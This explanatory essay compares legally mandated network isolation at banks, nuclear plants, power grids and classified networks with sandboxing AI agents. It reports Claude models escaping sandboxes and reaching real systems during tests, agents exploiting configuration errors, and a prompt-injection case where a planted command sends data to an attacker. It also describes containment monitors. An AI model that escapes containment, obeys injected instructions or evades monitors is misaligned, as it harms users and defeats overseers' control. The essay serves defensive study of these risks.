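# What legally required network isolation teaches about containing AI agents with tool access

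## What network isolation means, in law and for AI agents

Network isolation means keeping a computer or network from exchanging data with others, either entirely or except through a few named points. Banks, armed forces, electricity companies and nuclear plants use it to protect the machines whose failure would do the most damage, and some laws require them to. An attacker on the internet cannot break into a computer that no message from the internet can reach. But isolation also blocks software updates, remote staff and online services, so regulators who require it tend to grant exemptions, usually with conditions.

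Developers of AI agents face the same trade-off. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to run code, read files, browse the web or send requests to another company's service. Much of that work needs a network connection, and a connection that carries useful traffic can also carry stolen data or an attack on someone else's computer. South Korean banks and American nuclear plants have worked under rules about such connections for more than a decade, and their experience can help developers judge what to expect from isolating an agent.

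### One request, five barriers

Suppose an engineer in the head office of an electricity company wants this morning's turbine temperatures, which are stored on a server inside a power station. The office computer sends the server a request, and the server replies. The station's network is operational technology, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as programmable systems that monitor or change things in the physical world. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends separating such a network from the corporate one, partly because office staff need email, web access and remote log-ins, which a plant network normally forbids. NIST also accepts that cost and business needs often force a connection between the two.

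What happens to the engineer's request depends on how the company has separated the networks. The strictest way is an air gap, in which no cable or wireless link joins the station to any other network, so the request never leaves the office. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) also requires any transfer across the gap to be manual, under human control, such as a person carrying a disk from one computer to another across the room. The engineer could therefore get the temperatures by asking someone at the station to copy them onto a disk, but anything else on the disk would cross the gap too.

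A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass in one direction only. If the station points it outward, the engineer's request stops at the diode, because the hardware cannot carry a signal inward. As NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry explains, these products combine the one-way hardware with software that copies databases and imitates servers, so the engineer can still see the temperatures by querying a duplicate on the office side. An organisation that guards secrets can turn the diode round, so that documents come in and nothing leaves. The request would then reach the server, but the answer would never return. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes in its security manual that a diode therefore requires separate paths for incoming and outgoing data.

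A perimeter allows two-way exchange across a boundary, but only at monitored access points. The usual access point is a firewall, a device that drops any message its rules do not permit. The protection depends on those rules, which people write and can get wrong. NIST advises companies to sort their equipment into levels, with sensors and motors near the bottom and corporate systems at the top, and to permit connections only between neighbouring levels. A company can also put a buffer zone between office and plant. The engineer's request would pass through the firewall to a data server in the buffer zone. If the engineer sent it directly to a turbine controller instead, the firewall would drop it and, if properly set up, log the attempt.

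Logical separation relies on software running on shared equipment. South Korea's financial regulator, the FSC (2022), contrasts it with physical separation, which gives each employee two computers, one for each network. Under logical separation, the employee has one computer, which virtualisation software divides into two that behave like separate machines. If the engineer sends the request from the half that faces the internet, the virtualisation software stops it, because that half has no route to the station. A request from the other half goes through. Both halves share a processor and memory, so the separation holds only if the software has no exploitable flaw and administrators set it up correctly.

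The loosest form is an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or actions permitted. The office computer keeps its ordinary connection, and a program along the way checks each destination against the list. The program blocks a request to the station's server unless that server is listed. Companies often combine the forms. A firewall's rules can amount to an allowlist, and a plant may put a diode around its controllers and firewalls further out.

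All of these barriers sort traffic by where it comes from or where it is going. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for access, wherever it comes from, instead of trusting whatever is inside a perimeter. A checkpoint close to the server would verify who the engineer is and whether they may read this data at this moment, and it would check a colleague inside the station the same way. The case for zero trust starts with NIST's point that a firewall between two zones does not stop an intruder from moving between machines within one of them. NIST also warns that some industrial controllers cannot support the technology that zero trust needs.

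### An agent that needs a package

People use "agent" for quite different systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program called the runtime sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, the runtime executes it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The model can reach files and networks only through its tools, so a developer can put a barrier there.

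The barrier is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what code or an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains why a sandbox has to cover both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out secret keys it found on the disk, while one with unrestricted disk access could tamper with system files to open a network connection.

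Suppose a developer asks the agent to make a program save its results as a spreadsheet. The agent reads the code, finds that the project lacks a package for writing spreadsheets, and runs a command to install one. The command sends a request to a package registry, a public server from which programmers download shared code. The sandbox determines whether the package arrives, and the large providers have built their sandboxes differently.

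OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, runs in two phases. The setup phase has network access and installs the packages that the developer has specified. The system then removes any stored passwords and keys, and the agent starts work offline. If the agent tries to install a package the developer didn't specify, the command fails. The developer can give the agent network access, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the options, which range from an empty allowlist to no restrictions. One intermediate option is a preset list of about seventy domains that programmers commonly need, including all of google.com, microsoft.com and github.com, which host much more than packages. Another setting blocks the types of web request that ordinarily send data but allows those that ordinarily fetch it.

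According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, a new environment starts with an allowlist of package registries and certain other domains, so the agent can install packages during a task, but requests to unlisted sites fail. Requests to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, go through a separate proxy (an intermediary server) that keeps the developer's real credentials outside the sandbox. Connectors to outside services, however, run through Anthropic's own servers, where the environment's allowlist does not apply. GitHub's own agent has a comparable default, described in GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall*, of a firewall with a recommended allowlist for downloading packages. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning can appear in the code change that the agent submits for human review.

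None of these setups is an air gap. Even in Codex's offline phase, software enforces the isolation, and commands and results still pass between the sandbox and the model. Allowlists are looser still, because they control where a request goes but may not check what it contains. Anthropic warns that the standard proxy in Claude Code's sandbox filters requests by domain name without decrypting their contents, so allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak.

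A sandbox is also different from an approval rule. OpenAI uses the sandbox to set what the agent can technically do, and the approval rule to set when it must stop and ask. When Codex runs on a developer's own computer, the network is off by default, and the install command would bring up a request for permission. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company combines the two methods internally, with a policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But approval depends on someone paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that they looked less carefully the more prompts they saw.

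Even a download calls for caution because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub. The report includes a command that looks like part of a routine test. When the agent runs it, the command sends the note attached to the developer's latest code change to an attacker's server. The agent could not send the note if it were offline or if its allowlist did not include that server.

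### Two ways to write the rule

Regulators can require isolation by name, as South Korea's financial rule on network separation does. Choi and Kwak (2021), in *Rationalization of Network Segregation for Continuity of Financial Services Following COVID-19*, translate its core as a policy that "separates, blocks, and prohibits access to external networks" from internal business systems. An inspector can check whether the networks are separated, and a bank that relies on another safeguard instead is in breach, however good that safeguard is. Choi and Kwak found that banks could not use zero trust for remote work at the time, because the rule depends on a boundary between internal and external networks that zero trust disregards. To depart from the rule, a bank needs an exemption, such as the one for cloud software announced in the FSC's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software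 as a Service* (2026).

A law can instead require a result. The US nuclear rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires plant operators to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyber attacks and never mentions isolation. Isolation enters through the security plans that operators submit to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for approval, and through the guides the NRC publishes on what a plan might contain. NRC's *Final Regulatory Guide* (2010) points operators to a collection of security controls and a "defensive architecture", which places the most critical equipment behind the strictest network barriers. The NRC (2023) explains that such guides describe methods its staff find acceptable. An operator with a different method does not need an exemption from isolation, but it must persuade the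 NRC that the method gives the same assurance.

Under either form, a regulator may allow a compensating measure, which is a different safeguard in place of the one the rule requires. This differs from an exemption. NIST, which uses the term "compensating controls", says they are not waivers, and that the organisation must explain why it could not apply the original safeguard and how the substitute gives equivalent protection. In practice, exemptions and compensating measures often occur together, since a regulator can make the measures a condition of the exemption.

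Some network isolation requirements come from contracts rather than law. A bank that joins Swift, the network banks use to exchange payment messages, agrees to Swift's security controls, which include shielding its Swift systems from the rest of its office network.

### Keeping out and keeping in

The electricity company wants to keep attackers out of the power station. Korea's FSC likewise describes network separation for banks as a way to protect internal systems from external attacks. A developer who puts an agent in a sandbox is largely trying to keep something in, by preventing the agent from sending out data it can read or acting on other people's computers.

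Shirey distinguishes between outside and inside attacks. An outside attack starts beyond the perimeter and comes from someone with no authorisation. In an inside attack, an authorised entity uses its access in a way that whoever granted it did not approve. An agent is an insider by design because it needs access to files and tools to do its task. Anthropic lists three sources of danger from agents: a user who directs the agent to do harm, a model that takes a harmful action nobody requested, and an external attacker. The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved. Prompt injection has features of both kinds of attack, because someone outside the perimeter supplies instructions that the agent carries out from inside.

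Keeping intruders out and keeping an agent in can require opposite equipment. A diode that points out of a power station stops every intruder who comes over that link, but it would let an agent inside the station send out any data. Containing an agent depends mostly on controlling outbound traffic, meaning data that leaves a protected environment, rather than the inbound traffic that matters most for keeping intruders out. NIST notes that companies running industrial plants vary considerably in how they control outbound traffic, and it suggests making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones.

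### Three views and five questions

Supporters of full isolation hold that the most dangerous systems should have no connection to outside networks at all. Supporters of controlled connections would let traffic through at a small number of monitored points and concentrate their defences there. Others would replace isolation with continuous checks on every request, wherever it comes from. The disagreement turns on five questions:

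1. Does the isolation exist in practice, or only on paper?
2. Do exemptions undo the rule?
3. Does isolation limit the damage once someone has broken in?
4. What does isolation cost in usefulness?
5. Do rules built to keep attackers out help to keep an agent in?

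## The case for full isolation

Supporters of full isolation argue from the worst case. If an attacker disabled the systems that shut down a reactor, the core could melt and release radiation, which no later repair would undo. They argue that it is safest not to connect such systems at all. A firewall protects a plant only while its software has no exploitable flaw, its owner keeps up with patches, and its rules correctly specify what to let through. Isolation avoids these weaknesses because a missing connection has no software to patch and no rules to get wrong.

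The argument for full isolation grows stronger with the number of attacks. Suppose a barrier stops 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. Over 10,000 independent attempts, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once, and attackers on the internet can make attempts from anywhere with little effort. Removing the link prevents every attack that would have come over it. Attacks by other routes remain possible, and the machine must be able to do its job without the link. A reactor's shutdown system can, because its sensors, logic and the equipment it triggers are all inside the plant.

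### From "high assurance" to five levels

The US nuclear rule, Section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, leads to isolation only indirectly. It demands "high assurance" without mentioning isolation, and it covers the computers behind a plant's safety, security and emergency functions, along with any support system whose compromise would harm those functions. The operator must identify this equipment, protect it, and be able to detect an attack, respond to it and recover. "High assurance" is a lower bar than the phrase suggests. According to the NRC staff's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the commissioners who head the agency treat it as equivalent to "reasonable assurance" when they decide how much regulation is appropriate.

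That document is a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71, which supplies the architecture that the rule leaves out. The NRC first issued the guide in 2010 and finished the revision in February 2023. The NRC's notice of the final version, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), lists clearer advice on defence in depth (several layers of protection) among the changes. The agency's inspector general names the revised guide as one of the usual bases for operators' security plans (NRC OIG, 2026).

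An operator following the draft first identifies the plant's critical digital assets, meaning equipment whose compromise could harm the functions in the rule. A typical plant has hundreds of systems to review. For each one, the operator considers the worst case, assuming that no existing safeguard would work. Offline equipment is not exempt, because the staff count a disk carried between two machines as an indirect connection.

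The operator then assigns each asset to one of five levels, which the staff picture as concentric rings. The rings roughly follow the plant's physical zones, from public areas outside to the "vital area" around the most important equipment. Firewalls, diodes and similar devices are placed at the boundaries between rings. The innermost ring, Level 4, contains the safety and security equipment and the systems they depend on. The draft does not assign emergency preparedness to Level 4, presumably because emergency staff must communicate with people outside the plant.

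Data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. Suppose a sensor in Level 4 measures the temperature of the reactor's coolant. A transmitter sends the reading to a receiver in Level 3, and a second one-way link carries it to Level 2. From there it can pass through a firewall to an engineer in the company's offices. If someone steals the engineer's password and sends a command back, the command may reach Level 2 but cannot reach Level 3, because the equipment at that boundary has no transmitter on the outer side. The NRC's staff prefer this kind of hardware for enforcing one-way flow but do not require it.

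When a device in an outer level initiates communication with a critical asset further in, the draft recommends a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy, which is a form of allowlist. The operator must fully justify each exception and analyse its security risk. The policy is hard to combine with one-way flow, because an exception needs another kind of link at any boundary where a diode only lets data out.

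In 2021, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews safety questions for the NRC, described the original guide as prohibiting outer levels from starting communication with inner ones. The draft revision allows such communication, but an operator has to justify each use.

Equipment behind a diode still needs software updates, but nobody can send them through the diode. The draft accepts an update that arrives by another route if the operator applies several different security measures, which together must ensure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. An engineer might download the file on an office computer, check the manufacturer's digital signature, scan the file with two different products, copy it to a disk used only for updates, and check it again inside the plant. Unknown malware could still get through,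 because scanners can miss it and a signature proves only that the file is the one the manufacturer signed.

NRC staff also describe "digital isolation", which is close to full isolation in the strict sense. A critical asset isolated this way has no digital pathway to any other digital device, and the staff say this can meet many of the rule's requirements. A plant can still get measurements out through analogue signals at chosen points. For example, an electric current that rises with temperature can drive a dial or recorder in another room, but it cannot carry a program back.

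### Why the NRC's advisers wanted hardware

The fullest argument for this architecture comes from a dispute inside the NRC. An early version of the instructions for staff who review digital safety systems favoured one-way devices between the most important systems and the less important ones, but later versions dropped the passage. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for one-way hardware in November 2020, and the staff replied that instructions for reviewers could not impose a specific design. The committee then took the matter to the NRC's chairman in *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (2021).

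The committee accepted that digital instruments make plants run better, but it was concerned about two-way links whose behaviour depends on software. If software controls what may cross a boundary, an attacker who takes over the software can change what gets through. The committee wanted hardware to enforce one-way communication on every link from a highly important safety system to a less important one. The staff complained that this would impose a design, but the committee rejected the complaint because companies could still choose or design the device themselves.

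The committee offered three recent events as evidence. The most relevant was the discovery that a widely used firewall product contained a backdoor, a hidden way in that exposed supposedly secret communications. Intruders could therefore get through the network boundary using the device meant to guard it. Another was an espionage campaign that reached the networks of the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, along with other federal agencies and hundreds of companies. This shows that well-resourced organisations get breached, but the committee did not trace how the intruders got in. The third was a report that an attacker had raised the lye setting in a Florida city's water system to more than a hundred times its normal level before an operator corrected it. The FBI later said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the change, so this example supports the argument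 least.

The committee gives two reasons to doubt that security software could protect a plant that keeps its two-way links. The first is that such software is reactive and stops only attacks that somebody has already observed. The second is that adding it to the operating systems of the computers that run a plant would disrupt critical functions, and the constant upgrades it needs would create new opportunities to bring in malware. The first reason also counts against the committee's preferred design, because a plant with diodes still relies on scanners to check the updates it carries past the diodes. It counts less heavily there because the scanning is less frequent. A scanner on a live connection has to classify all the traffic correctly, all the time, whereas an operator can choose when to bring in an update and can spend a week checking it.

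The committee also objected to the timing of the NRC's reviews. The agency considered cybersecurity under section 73.54 late in a plant's life cycle, when the licensee was already installing or operating equipment at the site. By then the licensee might have finished designing its digital systems, and adding a one-way device could require a licence amendment, causing delay and expense. The committee wanted reviewers to apply Regulatory Guide 5.71 at the design stage. The developers of two reactor designs, NuScale and APR-1400, had already adopted one-way hardware. This is good evidence that the approach is practical for new reactors, but it is little guide to the cost of refitting old ones.

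The committee got only part of what it asked for. Gavrilas (2023), in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, reports that the chairman ordered a review, and that a team of NRC experts recommended adding a reference to the agency's guide on computers in safety systems to make designers more aware of security features they could build in early. The revised guide includes the reference and explains how applicants can use the two guides together. But encouraging designers to consider security early is much weaker than telling reviewers to accept only one-way hardware.

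### Laws that name the barrier

Chinese law leaves power companies less choice. The *Regulations on Security Protection of Power Monitoring Systems*, which the National Development and Reform Commission issued as Order No. 14 in 2014 and replaced with Order No. 27 in 2024, govern the computers that monitor and control electricity production and supply. Companies must separate a production control zone from a management information zone and install a dedicated one-way isolation device between them. The 2014 text required a state-designated body to certify the device, but required only a firewall or equivalent between areas inside the production zone. Using a substitute such as a firewall at the main boundary is a breach however well it works, as it is under South Korea's rule for banks.

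The separation of US classified networks from the internet rests on several layers of rules. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), resembles the nuclear rule. It directs each agency to establish procedures that keep unauthorised people out of computer systems holding classified material, but it does not prescribe an air gap. National Security Directive 42 (1990) gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) authority to approve security standards and equipment for such systems, and the separation follows from standards and connection rules at that level. Companies that hold classified material come under 32 CFR Part 117, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual.

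The best-known product of these rules is SIPRNet, which the US military uses for material up to the secret level. SIPRNet is separate from the internet, but it is not strictly an air gap, because its traffic can cross shared long-distance lines under NSA-approved encryption and the government approves devices that pass data between networks of different classifications. New Zealand is more explicit about equipment. The GCSB requires a diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, between any network for "New Zealand Eyes Only" material and a foreign network. The diode must have passed independent testing to at least the fourth of seven levels of rigour. The agency also advises monitoring the volume of data that crosses a diode, because a sudden change may be a sign of malicious activity.

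American nuclear law does require isolated computers in one case, to protect documents. Safeguards Information is sensitive but unclassified material about the security of nuclear plants and materials, and operators may currently store it only on standalone computers. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would loosen that rule by letting authorised people view the material from networked computers through a virtual desktop, which shows a document on the screen while the file stays on a protected server. The NRC argues that standalone computers are a significant burden, especially for companies designing new reactors, and that cybersecurity has matured since it last changed the rule. It also says the existing restrictions don't match the threat or the material's unclassified status.

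The proposal appears to have still been pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the same presidential order to speed up licensing.

Supporters of isolation can accept this change without giving up their main argument, because a leaked document does less harm than a damaged reactor. The NRC is also moving towards distinguishing between reactors by the harm an attack could cause. It has created section 73.110, an alternative to section 73.54 that suits reactor types other than the large water-cooled ones now in service. The NRC's draft guidance for the new section, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), has operators work through the possible consequences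 of an attack, including radiological sabotage and physical intrusion. The case for isolating a reactor's computers would be weaker if no attack on them could release much radiation. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) also lists a second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71. In a presentation on future technology, the NRC warned that remote access and autonomous operation could jeopardise plants' current architecture.

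### Sealing the test environment around an agent

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to tests of how well its models can hack. In a cybersecurity evaluation, testers give an agent a practice target and see whether it can break in. They often reduce the safeguards that normally stop the model from hacking, since otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards. The tests encourage persistence and inventive ways around obstacles, and testers repeat them many thousands of times. Such an agent is probably the worst kind to give a route to other people's computers.

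After Claude models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic published a set of practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026. It follows them in its own tests and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

By default, the evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model's API, through which a program sends text to the model and receives its replies. Testers should keep the API keys outside the sandbox and verify the configuration before every evaluation.

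The sandbox has one permitted connection because it contains only the agent's tools and practice targets, while the model usually runs on a provider's servers. Cutting that connection would stop the test unless the testers had a copy of the model inside the sandbox, and developers guard such copies closely. This arrangement resembles the NRC's "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy, with a single exception.

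Keeping API keys outside the sandbox limits what an agent could do with that exception. An API key works much like a password. An agent that found one in a file could use it to start other sessions with the model, perhaps where nobody was monitoring them. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key instead, as one does for GitHub credentials in Anthropic's cloud environments.

The arithmetic about repeated attempts assumed that failures were independent, but one wrong setting can leave the internet open in every run of an evaluation. A single check before the evaluation can catch that error. The NRC's staff advise nuclear operators to follow a slower version of the same procedure, in which they trace each cable from a critical asset to its far end and resolve any connection that the plant's records do not show. Sandboxes need more frequent checks because a tester can rebuild one in minutes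 and get a setting wrong each time, while cables tend to stay in place between inspections.

The argument for isolation is weaker when applied to the usual sandbox. Unlike a diode, the sandbox depends on correct code and settings, which isolation was meant to make unnecessary. Anthropic treats this as a real risk. It has moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, and it is asking unreleased models to try to break out of its virtualisation software so that it can fix the flaws they find. Testers could get closer to the nuclear standard by running the sandbox on a separate machine whose only cable leads to a device that relays messages to the API.

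Anthropic does not propose to seal every agent this way. The practices do not apply to customers who use models with their safeguards in place, such as Claude Fable 5. Some cybersecurity evaluations may also need the internet, and for those, Anthropic works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model goes beyond its declared task. Hacking tests suit isolation better than most agent work because the testers can build everything the agent needs inside the sandbox. Anthropic has also applied the principle to a much larger system by setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which leaves room for exceptions.

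### What a diode leaves open

Critics of isolation object that attackers have other ways in, and that a plant that relies on isolation may neglect them. The NRC's staff agree with much of this. They write in the draft guide that using a data diode alone "does not provide adequate protection", and they list four routes around it. A supplier can deliver compromised equipment. A worker can bring in malware on a USB stick or a maintenance laptop. A wireless device can create a link that bypasses the diode, and a person standing next to the machine can interfere with it directly.

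The staff are similarly cautious about computers with no data connections. They think the lack of a connection "greatly enhances" security against threats from outside the plant, but many off-the-shelf components come with communications hardware, and someone can connect an isolated system by accident. Section 73.54 does not distinguish between connected and standalone systems, so the staff tell operators to protect both with equal diligence.

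The remedy is to use other controls alongside the diode. If malware arrives on a laptop and alters a critical asset, these controls should allow the plant to detect the change, limit its effects and restore the equipment before any harm occurs. The rule also requires operators to be able to detect attacks, respond and recover, and a diode does none of those things.

Supporters of isolation can concede all of this and still want the diode. It closes the route that anyone in the world could use, and the remaining routes mostly require a compromised supplier, a careless or disloyal worker, or physical access to the plant. An attacker cannot try these routes ten thousand times in an afternoon. The operator also has fewer routes to watch and can inspect them more closely. But supporters cannot claim that isolation needs no judgement, because someone still has to decide which laptops may enter,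 which updates to trust and which exceptions to allow.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its evaluations. It found that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, and its new practices add several more. Before a series of tests, the model under evaluation examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape. Humans supervise this closely, and the model has no internet access, ideally runs inside a second sandbox, and is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. Testers also confirm that the task is possible, because an agent whose target is broken often looks for another way to finish.

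The wording of the prompt is another layer of containment. Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction remains clear even if someone has misconfigured the sandbox. The statement would then be false, and a model that believed it might mistake real systems for part of the simulation.

During the test, a monitor that has been given the permitted scope tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. In its own evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise certain behaviour, that can block an attempted escape before the tool call runs. The company also searched records of its recent internal evaluations for earlier failures. Among the tests that used its own sandbox tools, it found no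 case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to reach. It did find that models had exploited various configuration errors, but none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

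## The case for controlled connections

Supporters of controlled connections argue that some systems have to exchange data to be of any use. The control centre of an electricity grid, unlike a reactor's shutdown system, cannot do its job without outside links. Its operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so they need readings from distant power stations and substations and a way to send commands back. A bank that sends payments abroad is in a similar position. Supporters say that a law forbidding every link to such systems will either stop the work or push people into making unrecorded links. They would rather have the law keep links few and require the owner to name, monitor and justify each one.

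When few connections cross the boundary, the owner can concentrate its best equipment and staff on them. Naming them gives an inspector a list to compare with the actual cables and firewall settings, and monitoring them catches some of the attacks that get through. The written justification matters because connections accumulate. A supplier may need access for a week during a repair, and the firewall rule that let it in may still be there five years later. An owner who has to record why each rule exists is more likely to notice when the reason no longer applies.

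### How the grid standards ration connections

The North American power grid has some of the most detailed rules of this kind, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and can enforce them.

A company first ranks its computer systems by how much their loss or misuse could harm the grid. NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024) gives the highest rank to systems at the most important control centres, such as those that balance at least 3,000 megawatts of generation. Systems at a power station of 1,500 megawatts or more can rank as medium impact, and many smaller sites have only low-impact systems. A senior manager must approve the ranking at least every 15 months.

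A power station's computer system ranks as medium only if that system alone could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more within 15 minutes. At a plant with two 800-megawatt units, a shared control system would qualify, but entirely separate systems for each unit would not qualify under this test. The rule gives companies a reason to split up their equipment, which limits what one break-in can reach. But splitting also puts both units under lighter rules, even though an attacker who can break into one may well be able to break into the other.

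CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter around any high- or medium-impact system that connects to a network using a routable protocol. Traffic enters and leaves through access points, usually firewalls. The latest version, NERC's *CIP-005-8*, requires the company to permit only the communication it needs, document the reason and deny everything else. Failing to document a reason is a violation, though NERC rates it as less severe than letting unneeded traffic through. Control centres also need a way to detect malicious traffic in both directions. Even a network with no outside connection needs a perimeter, partly so that the company identifies everything else connected to it.

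Remote access has stricter rules. For example, CIP-005 forbids an engineer at a turbine manufacturer from logging in to a controller directly from home. The engineer must first log in to an intermediate system, a separate computer between remote users and the protected equipment. This login requires an encrypted connection and at least two proofs of identity, such as a password and a hardware token. A second session then runs from the intermediate system through the perimeter to the controller. Malware on the engineer's laptop would have to get through the intermediate system before it could attack the controller. The grid company must also be able to see which suppliers have open sessions and end those sessions.

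*Remote Access Advanced Topics* (2019), by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, explains how auditors check this arrangement. They read the firewall's rules and look for any protocol that could carry an interactive session from somewhere other than an intermediate system. They look for protocols because nobody can tell from the perimeter which program on the remote computer started the session. Any competent auditor can repeat the check and get the same answer. But the check covers only which connections are possible, and an engineer could still do damage through a legitimate session.

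### From "inside" to "protected by"

In March 2026, FERC approved a rewrite of CIP-005 and ten related standards in Order No. 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards*. The main reason was virtualisation, which lets machines move between servers and may put two machines of different importance on the same processor. A boundary around physical equipment therefore no longer reliably separates critical systems from the rest.

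The new wording says that critical systems "must be protected by" a perimeter, where the old wording said that they "shall reside within" one. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024) explains that the drafters also had zero trust in mind. Zero-trust designs put the checks at each resource or as close to it as possible, and the drafters write that in these designs "the concepts of 'inside' and 'outside' begin to fail."

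The revision lets a company keep its firewalls at the border, move the checks closer to each machine, or combine the two. The company must still permit only needed communication and deny the rest, which is the principle that supporters of controlled connections care about most. The drafters also want filtering to happen before traffic reaches the protected system and its operating system, so a firewall that runs on the system itself is a welcome addition but does not meet the requirement.

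The new freedom makes the perimeter depend more on software, which the NRC's advisers objected to at reactors. The drafters worried about side-channel attacks, in which one virtual machine learns another's secrets through the hardware they share. A less important machine that shares a processor or memory with a critical one must therefore meet the stricter requirements too, or run in a separate pool of hardware. The revised standard also restricts access to the management interfaces of the equipment that creates the perimeter, since anyone who controls those interfaces can change the perimeter. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's guide for utilities, warns that shared infrastructure can make a configuration error more damaging.

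The revision becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028. The standards take effect on the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after the order's effective date, 26 May 2026. That period ends on 26 May 2028, and the next quarter starts on 1 July. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) and *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, both give this date. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) incorrectly gives 1 April 2028. Companies can choose to comply early at three points, the first of which fell in late November 2026.

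### Watching the traffic inside

For years, the grid standards focused mainly on the perimeter. They assumed that authorized suppliers and employees were trustworthy, and did not require anyone to monitor activity inside. FERC decided in January 2023 that this was a gap, because an intruder who got past the perimeter could gain administrator privileges, move between machines unnoticed and run ransomware.

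The result was CIP-015, which FERC approved in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). It requires companies to monitor traffic between machines within the perimeter, detect anomalies and evaluate them. In practice, a company first has to learn what normal traffic looks like. A control server might poll the same forty substations all day. If a maintenance laptop tries to log in to dozens of devices, the monitoring system should raise an alarm and a person should investigate. The company must keep data about such anomalies and protect it from tampering, because intruders often try to delete the evidence. The standard covers all high-impact systems, including those with no outside connection.

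Supporters of controlled connections can partly answer the problem of repeated attacks by pointing to monitoring. If monitoring catches nine out of ten intruders before they do any harm, the 63% chance of at least one failure over 10,000 attempts becomes about a 10% chance of at least one harmful intrusion. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the connection's controls and the monitoring fail independently, and an intruder with a real operator's password may get past both. Monitoring also helps only if someone reacts in time, and an intruder can open a circuit breaker in seconds.

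FERC thought NERC's first version of the standard was too narrow. Firewalls, login servers and the computers that control door badges often sit outside the perimeter they protect. An attacker who took over one of them could send traffic into the perimeter that looked trusted, so FERC ordered NERC to extend the monitoring to them. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) reports that FERC approved the extended version on 10 August 2026. Control centres must start monitoring inside their perimeters by 1 October 2028, and other sites must follow in phases ending on 1 October 2031, almost nine years after FERC first asked for the standard. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed. The company sells such monitoring, and the sites it assesses may not be typical, but the figure suggests that many operators would struggle to notice an intruder.

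### Passing files between classified networks

Armed forces have more to lose from a bad connection, but they still need them. A planner on a secret network may need a weather file from an unclassified one, and an ally may need an image from the secret network. People can carry disks between networks, but that is slow and hard to supervise. A cross-domain solution is an inspected transfer device that passes selected data between networks of different classifications.

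*Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, published by Owl Cyber Defense, which makes these devices, describes the general design. If the planner requests the weather file, the device ends the network connection on the unclassified side, extracts the data and sends it across a one-way link. On the secret side, the device starts a new connection and delivers the file, so no live connection joins the two networks. Filters inspect the data on the way. Developers should build each filter independently so that one programming error does not defeat them all, and data must not be able to bypass them.

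The main danger is malware in files entering the secret network and leaked secrets in files leaving it. A filter can search an outgoing document for classification markings, but it would miss a secret that someone had retyped without the marking. Some transfers therefore need a person to read the file before release.

The approval process is much stricter than anything in the grid standards. A grid company decides for itself which traffic it needs, and auditors check its reasons later. An American military unit needs permission first, from several bodies:

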